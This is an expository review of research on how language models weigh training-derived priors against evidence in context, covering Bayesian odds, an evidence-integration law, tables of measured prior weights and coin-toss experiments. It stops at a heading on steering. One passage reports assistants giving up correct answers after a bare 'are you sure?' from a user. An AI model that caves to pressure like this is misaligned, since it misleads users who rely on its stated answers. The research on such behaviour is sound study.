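# When training-derived priors override observed evidence in language model reasoning

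## What a learned prior is, and when it should give way

A language model answers questions using both the expectations it learned in training, which cover nearly everything people write about, and whatever it can read or see while it works, such as a document, a photograph, a table of figures or the output of a program it has just run. The two usually agree, but they can conflict. For example, when a model is shown a picture of a dog with five legs and asked how many legs the animal has, it answers "four", which is a very good guess for dogs in general but wrong for this one. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) reports that models gave this answer when asked the same question about edited animal pictures.

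Models can also make the opposite mistake and let the prompt override a correct prior. A model that would otherwise name Paris as the capital of France may answer "London" because a sentence in its prompt says so. Whether the model should rely on its prior or the prompt depends on how strong each is, and in simple cases a short calculation shows which.

### Expectations and evidence

Before training, a model's weights (the adjustable numbers that turn its input into an output) are close to random. A training program feeds the model text, compares its guess at each next word or piece of a word with what follows, and adjusts the weights to make the real continuation a little more probable. Far more text describes dogs with four legs than with five, so after enough corrections the weights favour four as the number of legs a dog has, though nobody entered that number as a fact. Later training,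 in which the model imitates sample dialogues and learns which of two answers raters prefer, adjusts these expectations further.

A model's learned prior is the set of expectations it has from training before it receives the evidence in the case at hand. Part of the prior is what *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2025) calls parametric knowledge: facts that training encodes in the weights and that the model can produce without supporting text in its context. Models whose full training corpus is public show how closely this knowledge follows the training text. *LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined one such family. The largest model in the family answered at least 80 percent of multiple-choice questions correctly when the material was in the corpus, and about 44 percent when the questions concerned later events.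 The study's filtering widened this gap, because it dropped any later question that a model could already answer unaided. The prior also includes expectations that no one would bother to write down, such as that photographs show ordinary objects, or that a column headed "temp" holds temperatures.

Context is everything the model can read while producing an answer, including the user's question, standing instructions, earlier turns of the conversation, documents and tool output. Evidence is the part of the context that bears on what is true, including the results of the model's own actions. A request to reply in French is context but not evidence. An instruction to treat a coin's chance of heads as exactly 55 percent, regardless of any tosses, is not evidence either. *Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) classes such an instruction as a constraint, which no run of tails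 should change. A list of past tosses that suggests the same figure is evidence, and anyone relying on it should revise the estimate after further tosses.

Whether a prior should give way also depends on what the question is about. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) pairs a picture of a blue strawberry with two questions: what colour the strawberry is in the picture, and what colour strawberries usually are. The correct answers are blue and then red, so a model that replies "red" to both is wrong only on the first. Similarly, *Task Matters* (2025) points out that a text passage contradicting general knowledge helps when the task is to report the passage but does harm when the task calls for that knowledge.

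An override occurs when one source decides the answer but correct weighing would have favored the other. The five-legged dog and the London answer are both overrides. Probability theory provides a standard for weighing the sources correctly.

### How much evidence is enough

Odds are the probability of a claim divided by the probability that it is false, so a 99 percent chance makes odds of 99 to 1. Bayes' theorem, in the odds form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) sets out, gives the rule for revising them:

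odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under a rival. If a screening test comes out positive for 90 of every 100 people with a disease and 9 of every 100 without it, the likelihood ratio for a positive result is 90 to 9, or 10 to 1, in favour of disease.

If the disease affects one person in a hundred, the odds that a patient is healthy are 99 to 1 before any test. A positive result divides those odds by 10, to 9.9 to 1. The patient is still very probably healthy, so a doctor or a model is right to keep that answer. Counting people gives the same odds. Among 10,000 people, 90 of the 100 who are ill test positive, and so do 891 of the 9,900 who are well. The test should still lower confidence in "healthy" from 99 percent to about 91, since roughly one in eleven patients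 who test positive is ill.

A second positive from an independent, equally accurate test divides the odds by ten again, to 0.99 to 1, or about even. If the second test instead reacts to the same harmless antibody as the first, it will be wrong about the same patients, so its result adds little. In the extreme case it adds nothing, and the odds stay at 9.9 to 1. Two news articles that copy one press release are similarly dependent. A single result with a ratio of 1,000 to 1 takes the odds from 99 to 1 down to roughly 1 to 10, so answering "healthy" would then be an error.

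Arbital's *Bayes' rule*, an online explainer, recommends using logarithms to get a feel for the strength of evidence, because updates then add instead of multiplying. In powers of ten, the prior in the example is worth about 2, an ordinary positive result subtracts 1, and the strong one subtracts 3.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a hypothesis with a probability of exactly 1 keeps that probability whatever evidence comes in. So if a model assigned zero probability to a dog having five legs, no photograph could change that.

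### Three faults with one symptom

Suppose the 1,000-to-1 result comes in and a model still answers "healthy". Something has gone wrong, but the answer alone does not reveal where.

The prior may be at fault. If a model starts at odds of a million to one when the facts warrant 99 to 1, it will still be at 1,000 to 1 after correctly weighing evidence worth 1,000 to 1. A prior can also be plain wrong, for instance because the world has changed since training. Alternatively, the model may give the evidence too little weight. It starts from 99 to 1 and reads the result correctly, but treats it as worth only 10 to 1. The model may also misread the evidence, for example by taking a positive result for a negative or failing to recognize a dog's fifth leg as a leg. Weighing the evidence correctly can't fix that mistake, because the model is working from the misreading.

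Sharper pictures may help a model that misreads them, but they won't help one that detects five legs and still reports four.

Of the three, the prior is the easiest to measure, because a researcher can ask the question without the evidence. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, treat the spread of a model's answers without evidence as the model's prior. Ling, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Debias in Text, Believe Your Eyes*, ask about an object's usual properties in several wordings, without a picture, and count how often the model gives the standard answer.

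Telling whether a model misread the evidence or underweighted it is harder. Ling and colleagues have the model describe the relevant detail before it answers. They also draw several answers to the same question, reasoning that a model that is sometimes right must have had the detail available. The description seems to be the better test, because an occasional correct answer is weak evidence that the model saw the detail. On a question with four options, blind guessing would be right at least once in eight tries about 90 percent of the time.

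A more direct method is to look inside the model. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, on the model's internal activity to test whether the leg count is encoded there. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) distinguishes what the model encodes from what its answer reads out. A probe can detect information that the rest of the network never uses, so finding the leg count doesn't show that the model uses it.

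Laubrock also borrows a distinction from signal detection theory, a branch of psychology, between leaning towards one answer and being unable to tell cases apart. A model that answers "four" to every picture may still give "five" a higher probability when the picture shows five legs. In that case it can tell the pictures apart but leans too far towards "four". If "five" gets no more probability for altered dogs than for normal ones, the extra leg is not affecting the answer, and moving the threshold will not correct the error.

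### Distrust, and the reverse error

A model is sometimes right to resist evidence because the evidence is poor. Kawada and Kellis show how to calculate the strength of evidence from the reliability of its source. When there are two possible answers, a source that is right ten times in eleven gives a likelihood ratio of 10 to 1 in favor of the answer it reports. A source that is right half the time gives a ratio of 1 to 1, so it leaves a prior of 99 to 1 unchanged.

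With more possible answers, the strength of a report also depends on how the source's errors are distributed. If a source that is right ten times in eleven chooses among ten answers, and its errors are spread evenly over the nine wrong ones, its report favours the answer it names by 90 to 1 over any single rival, because an error would rarely land on that particular answer. If all its errors fall on one popular misconception, the ratio for a report of that misconception falls back to 10 to 1.

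A claim can deserve distrust because of who makes it or because of what it says, a distinction that *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) takes from research on how people judge testimony. For example, a statistic with an impossibly narrow margin of error deserves doubt no matter who quotes it.

When a model keeps its answer despite contrary evidence, an observer can't tell from a single question whether the source was too unreliable to justify a change or the model gave the evidence too little weight. Varying the quality of the source shows which. A model that weighs evidence well changes its answer when the source is good but not when it is poor, while one that underweights evidence is liable to keep its answer in both cases.

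The reverse error occurs when weak or false evidence displaces a correct prior, as when a model abandons "healthy" after one ordinary positive test result. In a robotics test in *A Benchmark and Layered Evaluation Protocol for Evidence-Grounded Shared Belief Updating* (2026), a model switched its leading judgement to "anomalous", at a probability of 0.53, after one weak report that should not have changed that judgement. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) uses the stock example "The capital of France is London" to illustrate a context-memory conflict, in which the context gives one answer and parametric knowledge another. For systems that fetch documents before they answer, *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (2026) distinguishes compliance, where the system follows the fetched text, from resolution, where it detects the disagreement and decides between the two answers.

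Pressure from a user can have the same effect even when it carries hardly any evidence. A bare "are you sure?" has a likelihood ratio close to 1 to 1, yet *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) cites experiments in which assistants gave up correct answers after such challenges. The paper also cautions that a changed answer does not prove a changed belief, since nobody has established how faithfully the later answer reports what the model believes.

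No blanket policy avoids both errors. A model that always defers to its sources adopts all their mistakes, as Kawada and Kellis observe, and one that always resists them gains nothing from them.

### What a test has to know

If a test records only whether a model kept its answer, it can't be used to distinguish good judgement from stubbornness. The test must at least include the correct answer. Checking that a model's updates are consistent with its own probabilities is not a substitute. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) describes a model that assigns equal probability to every word. Bayes' rule then requires no update and the model makes none, so it gets a perfect score on an error-based measure of coherence even though it knows nothing.

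Knowing the right answer is also not enough to judge whether someone weighed the evidence correctly. Someone who keeps to "healthy" after one positive screening test will be wrong about one patient in eleven, and an evaluation that marked those cases as failures of reasoning would penalise correct weighing. The evaluator therefore has to know how reliable the evidence is. *ConflictScore* (2026), a measure of how models handle disagreeing documents, acknowledges a similar limitation. It treats all documents alike, so it cannot distinguish a dispute among good sources from one created by a bad source.

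Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Not to Trust?*, ask every question twice, once with a correct passage and once with an incorrect one, which shows both when a model trusts a wrong passage and when it rejects a correct one. Incorrect passages don't supply the answer, so a model that knows 60 percent of the answers unaided can score at most 60 percent on that half of the test and 80 percent overall. Because half the passages are wrong, a model whose level of suspicion suits this test may be far too suspicious when its sources are mostly reliable. Augenstein reports that synthetic test sets exaggerate the importance of conflicts, which are rare in the documents that real searches return.

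Each study design has different strengths and limits. Theory can specify what an ideal reasoner would do, but it can't show what any model does. Tasks with coin tosses or other accumulating observations have an exact right answer, though they resemble little of what people ask models to do. Documents that contradict a model's prior are closer to ordinary use, but a reader can't judge how much weight a bare statement deserves without knowing something about its source. Questions in medicine and climate science matter to people, but the strength of the evidence is often disputed. With altered images, anyone who looks can see the right answer, and also testing models on the unaltered originals, as in *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026), helps separate answers that follow the prior from other errors. Because the designer picks cases where the prior fails, these tests can't show how often it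 succeeds. Unfamiliar settings can show whether a learned habit carries over if they are new to the model, which is hard to verify when the training data is secret. Interventions on training data or internal activity can establish causes, but only in models that give researchers the necessary access. Reports from use show that a failure happens outside the laboratory, but not how often.

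## Theory: how a model's prior and new evidence combine

Bayes' rule is a standard for combining a prior with evidence, but whether language models follow it is an empirical question. Early work on this question grew out of research on in-context learning, a model's ability to learn a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights.

### In-context learning as implicit Bayesian inference

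Shown "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", and then "Marie Curie was", OpenAI's GPT-3 gives its highest probability to "Polish", although ordinary text seldom runs like that. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, offered an explanation. A model that predicts text well has to work out what kind of document it is reading. They proposed that it does the same with a prompt, using the examples as evidence about a hidden "concept" that they share. Its prediction is then an average over concepts:

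P(next word | prompt) = sum over concepts of P(next word | concept, prompt) × P(concept | prompt)

Training gives the model a prior over concepts, and the examples in the prompt change how probable each concept is. The inference is called "implicit" because nobody programmed the network to perform it.

The proof relies on strong assumptions. Each training document must come from a single concept, and each concept must be a hidden Markov model, a random process that moves between unseen states and emits a word at each. The trained model must have learned the resulting distribution exactly, and the concept behind the prompt must be one of those that generated the training text.

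Prompts also differ from training text. A biography usually goes from a name to a nationality to an occupation, while the prompt jumps from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Such jumps are improbable in training text, so they make it harder to tell which concept the prompt reflects. Xie and colleagues prove that the model still infers the right concept as examples accumulate, if each example provides more information distinguishing that concept from the others than the jumps add in error.

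When that condition holds, the odds from each example multiply. If each example favours the right concept by 3 to 1 after allowing for the jumps, seven examples favour it by more than 2,000 to 1, enough to overcome a prior of 1,000 to 1 against it. When the examples are too short to meet the condition, adding more may never single out the right concept. The resulting error is limited, though, because concepts that are hard to tell apart make similar predictions. Under some further assumptions, the extra error shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the length of an example.

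Xie and colleagues also trained small networks on artificial text generated from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples, but the networks failed on concepts outside the five, as a reasoner that gave those concepts a prior of zero would. In some settings, accuracy was lower with one example than with none, perhaps because the unusual format of the prompt was distracting, but it recovered as more examples were added.

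*The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) surveys several later accounts that are also Bayesian. *AutoElicit* (2024) describes an objection raised in 2024. When the order of observations carries no information, a Bayesian's forecast can't drift predictably. Someone who puts the chance of heads at 60 percent will revise that figure after the next toss, but the possible revised figures, weighted by how likely that person thinks each one is, must average 60 percent. Statisticians call this the martingale property. Language models violate it, so according to the objection, their in-context learning is not Bayesian.

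*LLMs Are Not (Consistently) Bayesian* reports that some ways of having a model take in evidence produced nearly Bayesian updates, while others produced a learned heuristic. The heuristic often did better on the task. Even an exact Bayesian update can be wrong if the probabilities that go into it are wrong, so this suggests that the models' own probabilities were inaccurate.

### The evidence-integration law

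If models are only sometimes Bayesian, it would help to know how far and in which direction they depart from Bayes' rule. Kawada and Kellis propose a law that expresses this departure as a number. It covers only the case where a model already leans towards some answers and a message from a user, a tool or another model proposes an answer.

In the running example, the problem is 4 × 28 + 15 and a calculator reports 137, when the right answer is 127. Checking the last digits would rule out 138 but not 137, since the right answer also ends in 7. If the model is itself prone to the mistake that gives 137, its prior already gives that answer some probability before the calculator reports it.

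Write q(y) for the probability that the model gives to answer y before the message, v for the proposed answer, and p(y) for the probability of y afterwards. For any rival answer y,

log [p(v)/p(y)] = log [q(v)/q(y)] + shift

So far this is bookkeeping, since the shift is whatever makes up the difference. The law adds an assumption: the shift consists of a multiple, a, of the prior log-odds, plus a "tilt", φ(v), towards the proposed answer. That gives

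log [p(v)/p(y)] = (1 + a) × log [q(v)/q(y)] + φ(v)

or, for the whole distribution,

p(y) ∝ q(y)^(1+a) × exp(φ(y))

where ∝ means "proportional to" and φ(y) is zero for every answer except v.

The exponent 1 + a is the prior weight. At a weight of 1, the prior counts in full. A weight between 0 and 1 flattens the original distribution, a weight of 0 removes its influence, and a weight above 1 sharpens it. The tilt covers what the message itself contributes, including the effects of its apparent sender, its wording and any checking by the model. Logarithms are natural, so each unit, or nat, multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

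For a Bayesian, a = 0. Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior q(y) by the probability of receiving this message if y is true, and that probability depends on the source, not on what the listener believed beforehand. Any exponent on q(y) other than 1 either counts part of the prior twice or discards part of it.

A Bayesian's tilt still depends on where the source's errors tend to fall, so "trust in the source" reduces to one number only when the source spreads them evenly over the wrong answers. If it is right with probability r and there are K possible answers, that number is

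φ = log [r/(1 − r)] + log (K − 1)

Suppose a model gives the true answer a probability of 0.80 and each of four wrong answers 0.05, and a message proposes one of the wrong answers. The prior log-odds of that answer against the true one are log(0.05/0.80), or about −2.77. Suppose also that the tilt is 2, the value a Bayesian would use for a source that is right about 65 percent of the time and spreads its errors evenly.

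With a prior weight of 1, the final log-odds are −2.77 + 2 = −0.77, so the odds of the error against the truth are 0.46. The probability of the truth drops from 80 percent to 61 percent but is still the highest. With a prior weight of 0.4, the log-odds are −1.11 + 2 = 0.89, so the odds are about 2.4, and the error has a probability of 55 percent against 23 percent for the truth. The message is the same in both cases, so the weak evidence overrides the correct answer only because the prior is discounted.

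The same discount helps when the prior is wrong. If the model had initially assigned a probability of 0.80 to a wrong answer and the message had proposed the correct one, a weight of 0.4 on the prior would have led the model to switch to the correct answer, while a Bayesian with the same prior would have stayed wrong.

### Prior weights in twelve models

Kawada and Kellis ran more than ten million trials on twelve models with downloadable weights from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Ministral families. The largest had 70 billion parameters. The trials covered eight domains: arithmetic, word problems, linear systems, logic puzzles, physics, DNA sequences, quantum systems and genetics. In separate trials, a model solved a problem unaided, judged a proposed answer, or solved the problem while shown the proposed answer. For the main tests, Kawada and Kellis switched off any thinking mode and told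 the model to answer with "no explanations, no working".

To estimate the prior weight, they proposed several wrong answers to each problem and compared each wrong answer's margin over the correct one before and after the message. Under the law, the slope relating the two margins is 1 + a. A Bayesian who trusts the source equally on every proposal has a slope of 1.

On arithmetic, the slope was between 0.20 and 0.65 in all nine models tested, and every prior weight measured in the other domains was also below 1. These models therefore discount their priors when given a candidate answer, contrary to the common view that models rely too heavily on what they learned in training.

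Models discounted tool results more than sentences from a user, as these arithmetic figures from Kawada and Kellis show. The last two columns give the share of trials in which a model adopted a wrong proposal.

| Model | Prior weight, user's sentence | Prior weight, tool result | Adopts an error it had not made itself | Adopts its own commonest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.51 | 0.11 | 46.7% | 94.3% |
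| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.65 | 0.35 | 66.0% | 99.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.85 | 0.44 | 62.6% | 99.3% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.60 | 0.00 | 55.5% | 93.9% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.61 | 0.42 | 6.6% | 65.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.30 | 0.11 | 92.3% | 98.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.33 | 0.11 | 88.7% | 99.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.45 | 0.22 | 84.7% | 95.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.44 | 0.33 | 66.3% | 97.1% |

All nine models also adopted a wrong value more often when a user wrote "my calculator showed" than when the user wrote "I believe the answer is", even though anyone who can write into the prompt can claim to have used a calculator.

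Measurement error may partly explain why these weights fall below 1. The probability that a model gives an answer under one particular prompt is a noisy measure of how strongly it favors that answer, and noise in a predictor flattens the fitted slope. Measurement error is less likely to explain the gap between the weights for tool results and user sentences, because both estimates use the same prior probabilities.

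The tilts were also large, with medians from about 7 to 36 nats depending on the model and the channel. The correct answers lay between 10 and 909. If a source's errors were spread evenly over those roughly 900 numbers, a Bayesian would use a tilt of 7 nats for a source that was right a little over half the time, which is reasonable. A tilt of 36 nats would be justified only if the source erred less than once in a trillion reports. Some models therefore give the message far too much weight, as well as giving the prior too little.

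### Familiar errors and the model's own competence

The table's last two columns compare each model's most common wrong answer from its unaided attempts with wrong answers about as far from the truth that the model had not produced. Every model adopted the familiar error more often. On 77 to 96 percent of the problems, depending on the model, that error already had more support than the correct answer, so proposing it usually reinforced a mistaken prior instead of displacing a correct one.

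Given its prior, a model should show some preference for familiar answers under Bayes' theorem. If an answer's prior odds are ten times higher, its final odds should also be ten times higher, given the same evidence. With a weight of 0.4 on the prior, they are only 2.5 times higher. By that standard, the main fault is that models accept unfamiliar errors too readily. They also accepted the most common error more often than its measured probability could explain, though noise may account for some of the difference. A test that gives a model arbitrary wrong values will therefore understate the danger from a tool that makes the same mistakes as the model.

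The effect of a wrong proposal also depends on how well the model would do without it. On problems that models almost never solved unaided, a proposal that was off by one raised the rate of correct answers from 0.4 percent to 15.6 percent. On problems they solved 76 percent of the time unaided, the same kind of proposal cut the rate to 22 percent. Kawada and Kellis describe such evidence as helping weaker models and harming stronger ones, but they mostly compare harder and easier problems for the same model.

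A wrong answer close to the truth may help a model that doesn't know the right one, because part of the tilt spills over onto the truth and other values near the proposal, as the researchers found when they scored the alternatives. This spillover also means that the law only approximates what happens to the rest of the distribution.

Losing some correct answers to wrong proposals is not a fault in itself. A Bayesian would lose some too, and would make up for it when the proposals were right. What matters is whether consulting the source pays overall, and it does when the source's reliability exceeds

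(G − W) / (C − W)

where G is the model's accuracy unaided, C its accuracy after a correct proposal and W its accuracy after a wrong one. Take C = 95 percent and W = 25 percent. A model that scores 60 percent unaided gains from any source that is right more than half the time, while one that scores 90 percent needs a source that is right at least 93 percent of the time.

In five of the nine models, this threshold rose above 1 on problems they were good at, so even correct proposals lowered their accuracy. A Bayesian who understands the source can't become less accurate on average by consulting it, so these models were clearly mishandling the proposals. Still, when the source was right 80 percent of the time and otherwise narrowly wrong, every model was more accurate always consulting it than never consulting it, averaged over problems of middling difficulty.

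Under the law, each message in a series also acts on the distribution left by the previous one, so the discounts multiply. If each message multiplies the prior's weight by 0.4, the original prior has a weight of 0.16 after two messages and 0.064 after three. Later messages should therefore count for more than earlier ones, and a second source that agrees with the first should add less than the first did. For a Bayesian with independent sources, order makes no difference and each agreeing source counts in full. In tests with pairs of messages, the models showed both effects the law predicts, though most discounted agreement less than it implies. Exact repetition did not fit the law. Eight copies of one tool result moved most models about as far as a single copy, which is close to how a Bayesian would treat a source that repeats itself.

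### Adopting an answer after rejecting it

Checking ought to protect a model from bad proposals, and logic puzzles make checking easy. Each puzzle asks for true-or-false values for 8 to 14 variables that satisfy a list of clauses such as "x1 or x4 or x6". Finding a solution takes some search, but a model can check a proposed one just by going through the clauses.

Kawada and Kellis gave all twelve models proposals that broke at least one clause. When asked to judge the proposals and allowed to write out their reasoning, eleven models rejected at least 90 percent of them and the twelfth rejected 73 percent. When asked to solve the puzzle with the same proposal in view, the models adopted 93 to 100 percent of the proposals they had rejected, and Qwen3-32B, which had rejected every proposal, adopted them all.

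The contrast between judging and solving reflects less badly on the models than it seems to, because the judging prompt let them write out their working while the solving prompt allowed only the answer. A model that has to write out the clauses to check them couldn't do so when solving. When limited to a one-word verdict, ten of the twelve models judged whole proposals no better than chance. The judging test that allowed working also contained only invalid proposals, so a model that rejected everything would have got a perfect score.

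Still, letting models write out their working often made little difference. On physics and DNA problems where the solving prompt allowed up to 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words) of working, ten of the twelve models typically used 33 or fewer. Gemma-4-31B was an exception. On circuit problems, it adopted 93 percent of wrong proposals when it had to answer at once, but only 21 percent in the third of trials where it worked longest. How often models adopted proposals they had rejected also varied by subject. On genetics puzzles, Ministral-14B adopted just 31 percent of the proposals it had rejected. In many cases, then, a model that fails is more likely to have skipped the check while solving than to have run it and ignored the result. Kawada and Kellis also traced proposals through the network's internals.

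### From proposed answers to raw observations

A proposed answer is an unusual kind of evidence because the model can adopt it just by copying it. A photograph of a five-legged dog contains no answer to copy, so the model has to extract the relevant fact and work out what it implies. If either step fails, the model's answer comes from its prior. A model can therefore discount its prior heavily when a calculator returns 137 and still answer "four" when asked how many legs the dog has.

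The form of the evidence matters even when its content is fixed. Li and colleagues gave models the same coin tosses either as a list or as a summary of the counts, and measured the resulting estimate's belief weight, the number of new tosses it was worth. For a Bayesian, 64 tosses are worth 64 in either form. Across nine models, they were worth 20 to 53 as a list and 9 to 151 as a summary. When a reasoning step first wrote out the counts, the same tosses were worth 58 to 67 in both forms. The answer then followed the written count even when it was wrong, much as other models followed a calculator that gave wrong results. Since belief weight varies this much between two versions of the same data, a prior weight measured on proposed answers is unlikely to hold unchanged for observations.

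Scientific findings are even less like a ready-made answer. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) tracked models' confidence in a hypothesis as they received up to 16 pieces of evidence. All 16 together multiplied the odds models gave the true outcome by between about 1.4 (Claude Opus 5) and about 2.7 (Qwen3 without its thinking mode). In the arithmetic tests, a single proposed answer typically multiplied the odds models gave that answer by a thousand or more. The comparison is loose because the strength of the scientific evidence is unknown. Claude Opus 5 may have given the findings too little weight, or it may already have known most of what they showed.

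## Experiments with accumulating observations

A researcher can calculate exactly how far a run of coin tosses should move a prediction, which is rarely possible with scientific findings. Suppose a coin has a fixed but unknown chance of heads, and every chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand (a uniform prior). After k heads in n tosses, the probability of heads on the next toss is

(k + 1) / (n + 2)

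The formula also shows why we can infer little about a belief from a single prediction. Someone who has seen 1 head in 2 tosses and someone who has seen 20 in 40 both put the chance of heads at 0.5. If both then see 16 more tosses with 12 heads, the first person's estimate rises to 14/20, or 0.70, and the second's only to 33/58, or 0.57.

### What models expect of a coin

Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, first tested small open models without giving them any evidence. They used 50 prompts such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on" and compared the probabilities of "heads" and "tails" as the next word. Every model favoured heads. When the prompt stated the coin's bias, base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, still gave heads a probability of roughly 60 to 80 percent, whatever the stated figure. Instruction-tuned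 models did somewhat better, mainly when the stated figure was 0 or 100 percent.

Actual flips had more effect. Three brought predictions noticeably closer to the coin's true bias, though even 100 did not eliminate the error. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the models' updates are broadly Bayesian and that most of the remaining error comes from poor priors.

The researchers' own fits suggest that the updates account for more of the error. In one test, the coin landed heads 75 percent of the time for 50 flips and 25 percent for the next 50. The models adapted faster than ordinary Bayesian updating allows, so the researchers added a discount that multiplies the accumulated counts by a factor γ before each new flip. The best-fitting values ranged from 0.31 to 0.91, depending on the model. This discount limits the combined weight of all the flips seen so far to that of 1/(1 − γ) flips, which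 is about 11 when γ is 0.91 and 1.4 when γ is 0.31.

Discounting earlier flips is sensible when a coin's bias changes, and a Bayesian who suspected a change would do it too. But if a model with a memory of 11 flips applies the same discount to a coin whose bias never changes, it discards most of a long record, and a better prior would not fix that.

*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) tested seven instruction-tuned Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. The benchmark has four tasks: estimating a coin's bias, predicting a viewer's film rating from earlier ratings, predicting an online forum's verdict on a personal dispute, and judging how urgently a patient needs care. In the coin task, the models saw one flip per turn, up to 100, and had to predict the next.

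The predictions usually moved in the right direction, more clearly in larger models, but by the wrong amount. Small models stayed too close to 0.5, while large ones often went close to 0 or 1 when the Bayesian answer was still moderate. Small models' predictions also depended on whether the flips arrived one per turn or all in one prompt.

Some of the large models' overconfidence may come from the wording of the question. "Predict the next flip" can be read as a request for the best guess, and the best guess for a coin that lands heads 75 percent of the time is always heads. Under that reading, a model would put nearly all its probability on heads even if it had estimated the bias perfectly.

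### The content and weight of a belief

Li and colleagues contrast a belief's weight, the number of new observations it is worth, with its content, the current prediction. In the example above, both people's beliefs had a content of 0.5, but the weights were 2 and 40.

To measure the weight, Li and colleagues give a model old evidence with a proportion π of heads, followed by m new tosses with a proportion κ of heads. They vary both proportions and fit

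new prediction = c + a × π + S × κ

Here a is how much of the old proportion survives, S is how strongly the new tosses pull, and c is a constant. The weight is

w = m × a / S

For a Bayesian with a uniform prior, 64 old tosses and 16 new ones, a is 64/82 and S is 16/82, so w = 16 × 4 = 64. A model that pulls all its probabilities towards the middle shrinks a and S by the same factor, which leaves w unchanged. The correct belief weight grows with the evidence, whereas the prior weight in the evidence-integration law should always be 1.

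Their nine models had 8 to 397 billion parameters. The table shows what 64 tosses were worth to each one, as a record of every outcome or as a summary of the counts. The researchers asked for either the expected number of heads in the next 100 tosses or the probability of heads on the next toss. Every figure in this table should be 64:

| Model | Record, next 100 tosses | Summary, next 100 tosses | Record, next toss | Summary, next toss |
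|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25 | 65 | 21 | 22 |
| Qwen3-8B | 40 | 56 | 32 | 13 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 46 | 52 | 21 | 13 |
| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
| Gemma-3-27B | unreadable | unreadable | 24 | 13 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 28 | 37 | 23 | 21 |
| Qwen3-235B | 34 | 100 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |

A weight below 64 means that the model changes its estimate too much in response to new tosses, and a weight above 64 means that it changes its estimate too little. Qwen3.8-27B made both errors with the same 64 tosses, depending on whether it was given the record or the summary. Larger models were no more accurate, with weights off by an average factor of 2.5 in the three largest and 2.1 in the six models of up to 32 billion parameters.

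A simpler comparison, which needs no fitted line, supports the same conclusion. In the six smaller models, Li and colleagues selected records and summaries that had led to nearly the same estimate, then added the same 16 tosses to each. In four models, the estimate moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far after a summary as after a record. In Qwen3.8-27B, it moved 2.5 times as far after a record as after a summary, and in Qwen3-32B it moved about as far after either.

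Even the position of the new tosses mattered. They had no effect on Llama-3.1-8B's prediction for the next toss when they continued the same line as the old record, but shifted it nearly twice as much as they should have when they were on a separate line.

The method also measures the strength of the learned prior. When the models estimated the next 100 tosses without having seen any, Llama-3.1-8B's prior was equivalent to 887 observations, compared with about 20 for Qwen3-8B and 7 for Qwen3.8-27B. A uniform prior is equivalent to 2. But when Llama-3.1-8B continued a sequence of tosses instead, its prior was equivalent to only 14, so the same model's prior can appear very strong or fairly weak depending on how a researcher measures its belief.

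### Writing out the counts

As the previous section noted, most of these errors disappear when a model first reasons in writing. Li and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-32B, Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen3.5-122B. After new tosses arrived, each model added the old and new counts and calculated one proportion from the total in at least 94 percent of its reasoning texts.

The main source of error was now counting a long record. The final answer matched the true counts in 94 to 99 percent of cases after a summary of 64 tosses, but in only 64 to 79 percent after a full record. Reasoning about a record was also long, with a median of about 1,900 to 11,100 tokens.

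Three proprietary models came much closer to 64 than most of the open ones. With reasoning switched off, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol gave a record a weight of 67 to 72 but a summary only 39 to 49, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon gave both forms 58 to 64. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 gave both 66, but its reasoning cannot be switched off and it nearly always reasoned briefly before replying. So not every current model makes the large errors in the table. It's unclear from the replies alone whether the proprietary models weigh evidence better or just count it before answering.

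### Why shown flips outweighed a stated bias

Li and colleagues also offer a partial explanation for Gupta's finding that observed flips outweigh a stated bias. A model can express a belief about a coin by continuing the sequence of outcomes or by stating an estimate, and in the smaller models the two methods gave different results.

Llama-3.1-8B shows the split most clearly. In its continuations, the probability of heads followed a record of 64 tosses with a slope of 0.74, where 1 would mean following it fully, and a stated rate with a slope of only 0.01. When the model estimated the next 100 tosses, the slopes were 0.02 for the record and 0.99 for the stated rate. Gupta and colleagues measured next-word probabilities, which are continuations. If they had asked this model for an estimate instead, they might have concluded that its answers depend on stated rates and not on observed flips.

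The split was less sharp in other models. Qwen3-8B's continuations followed a record with a slope of 0.45 and a stated rate with 0.38.

A model should hold a stated rate more firmly when its source is more reliable. Li and colleagues described the source as right either 95 or 55 percent of the time. A good reasoner would discount the less reliable source from the start and abandon its figure once the tosses contradicted it. Of the six models up to 32 billion parameters, only Qwen3-32B did both. After 16 tosses, it kept 83 percent of the reliable source's figure and 45 percent of the unreliable one's.

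### Beliefs installed by steering

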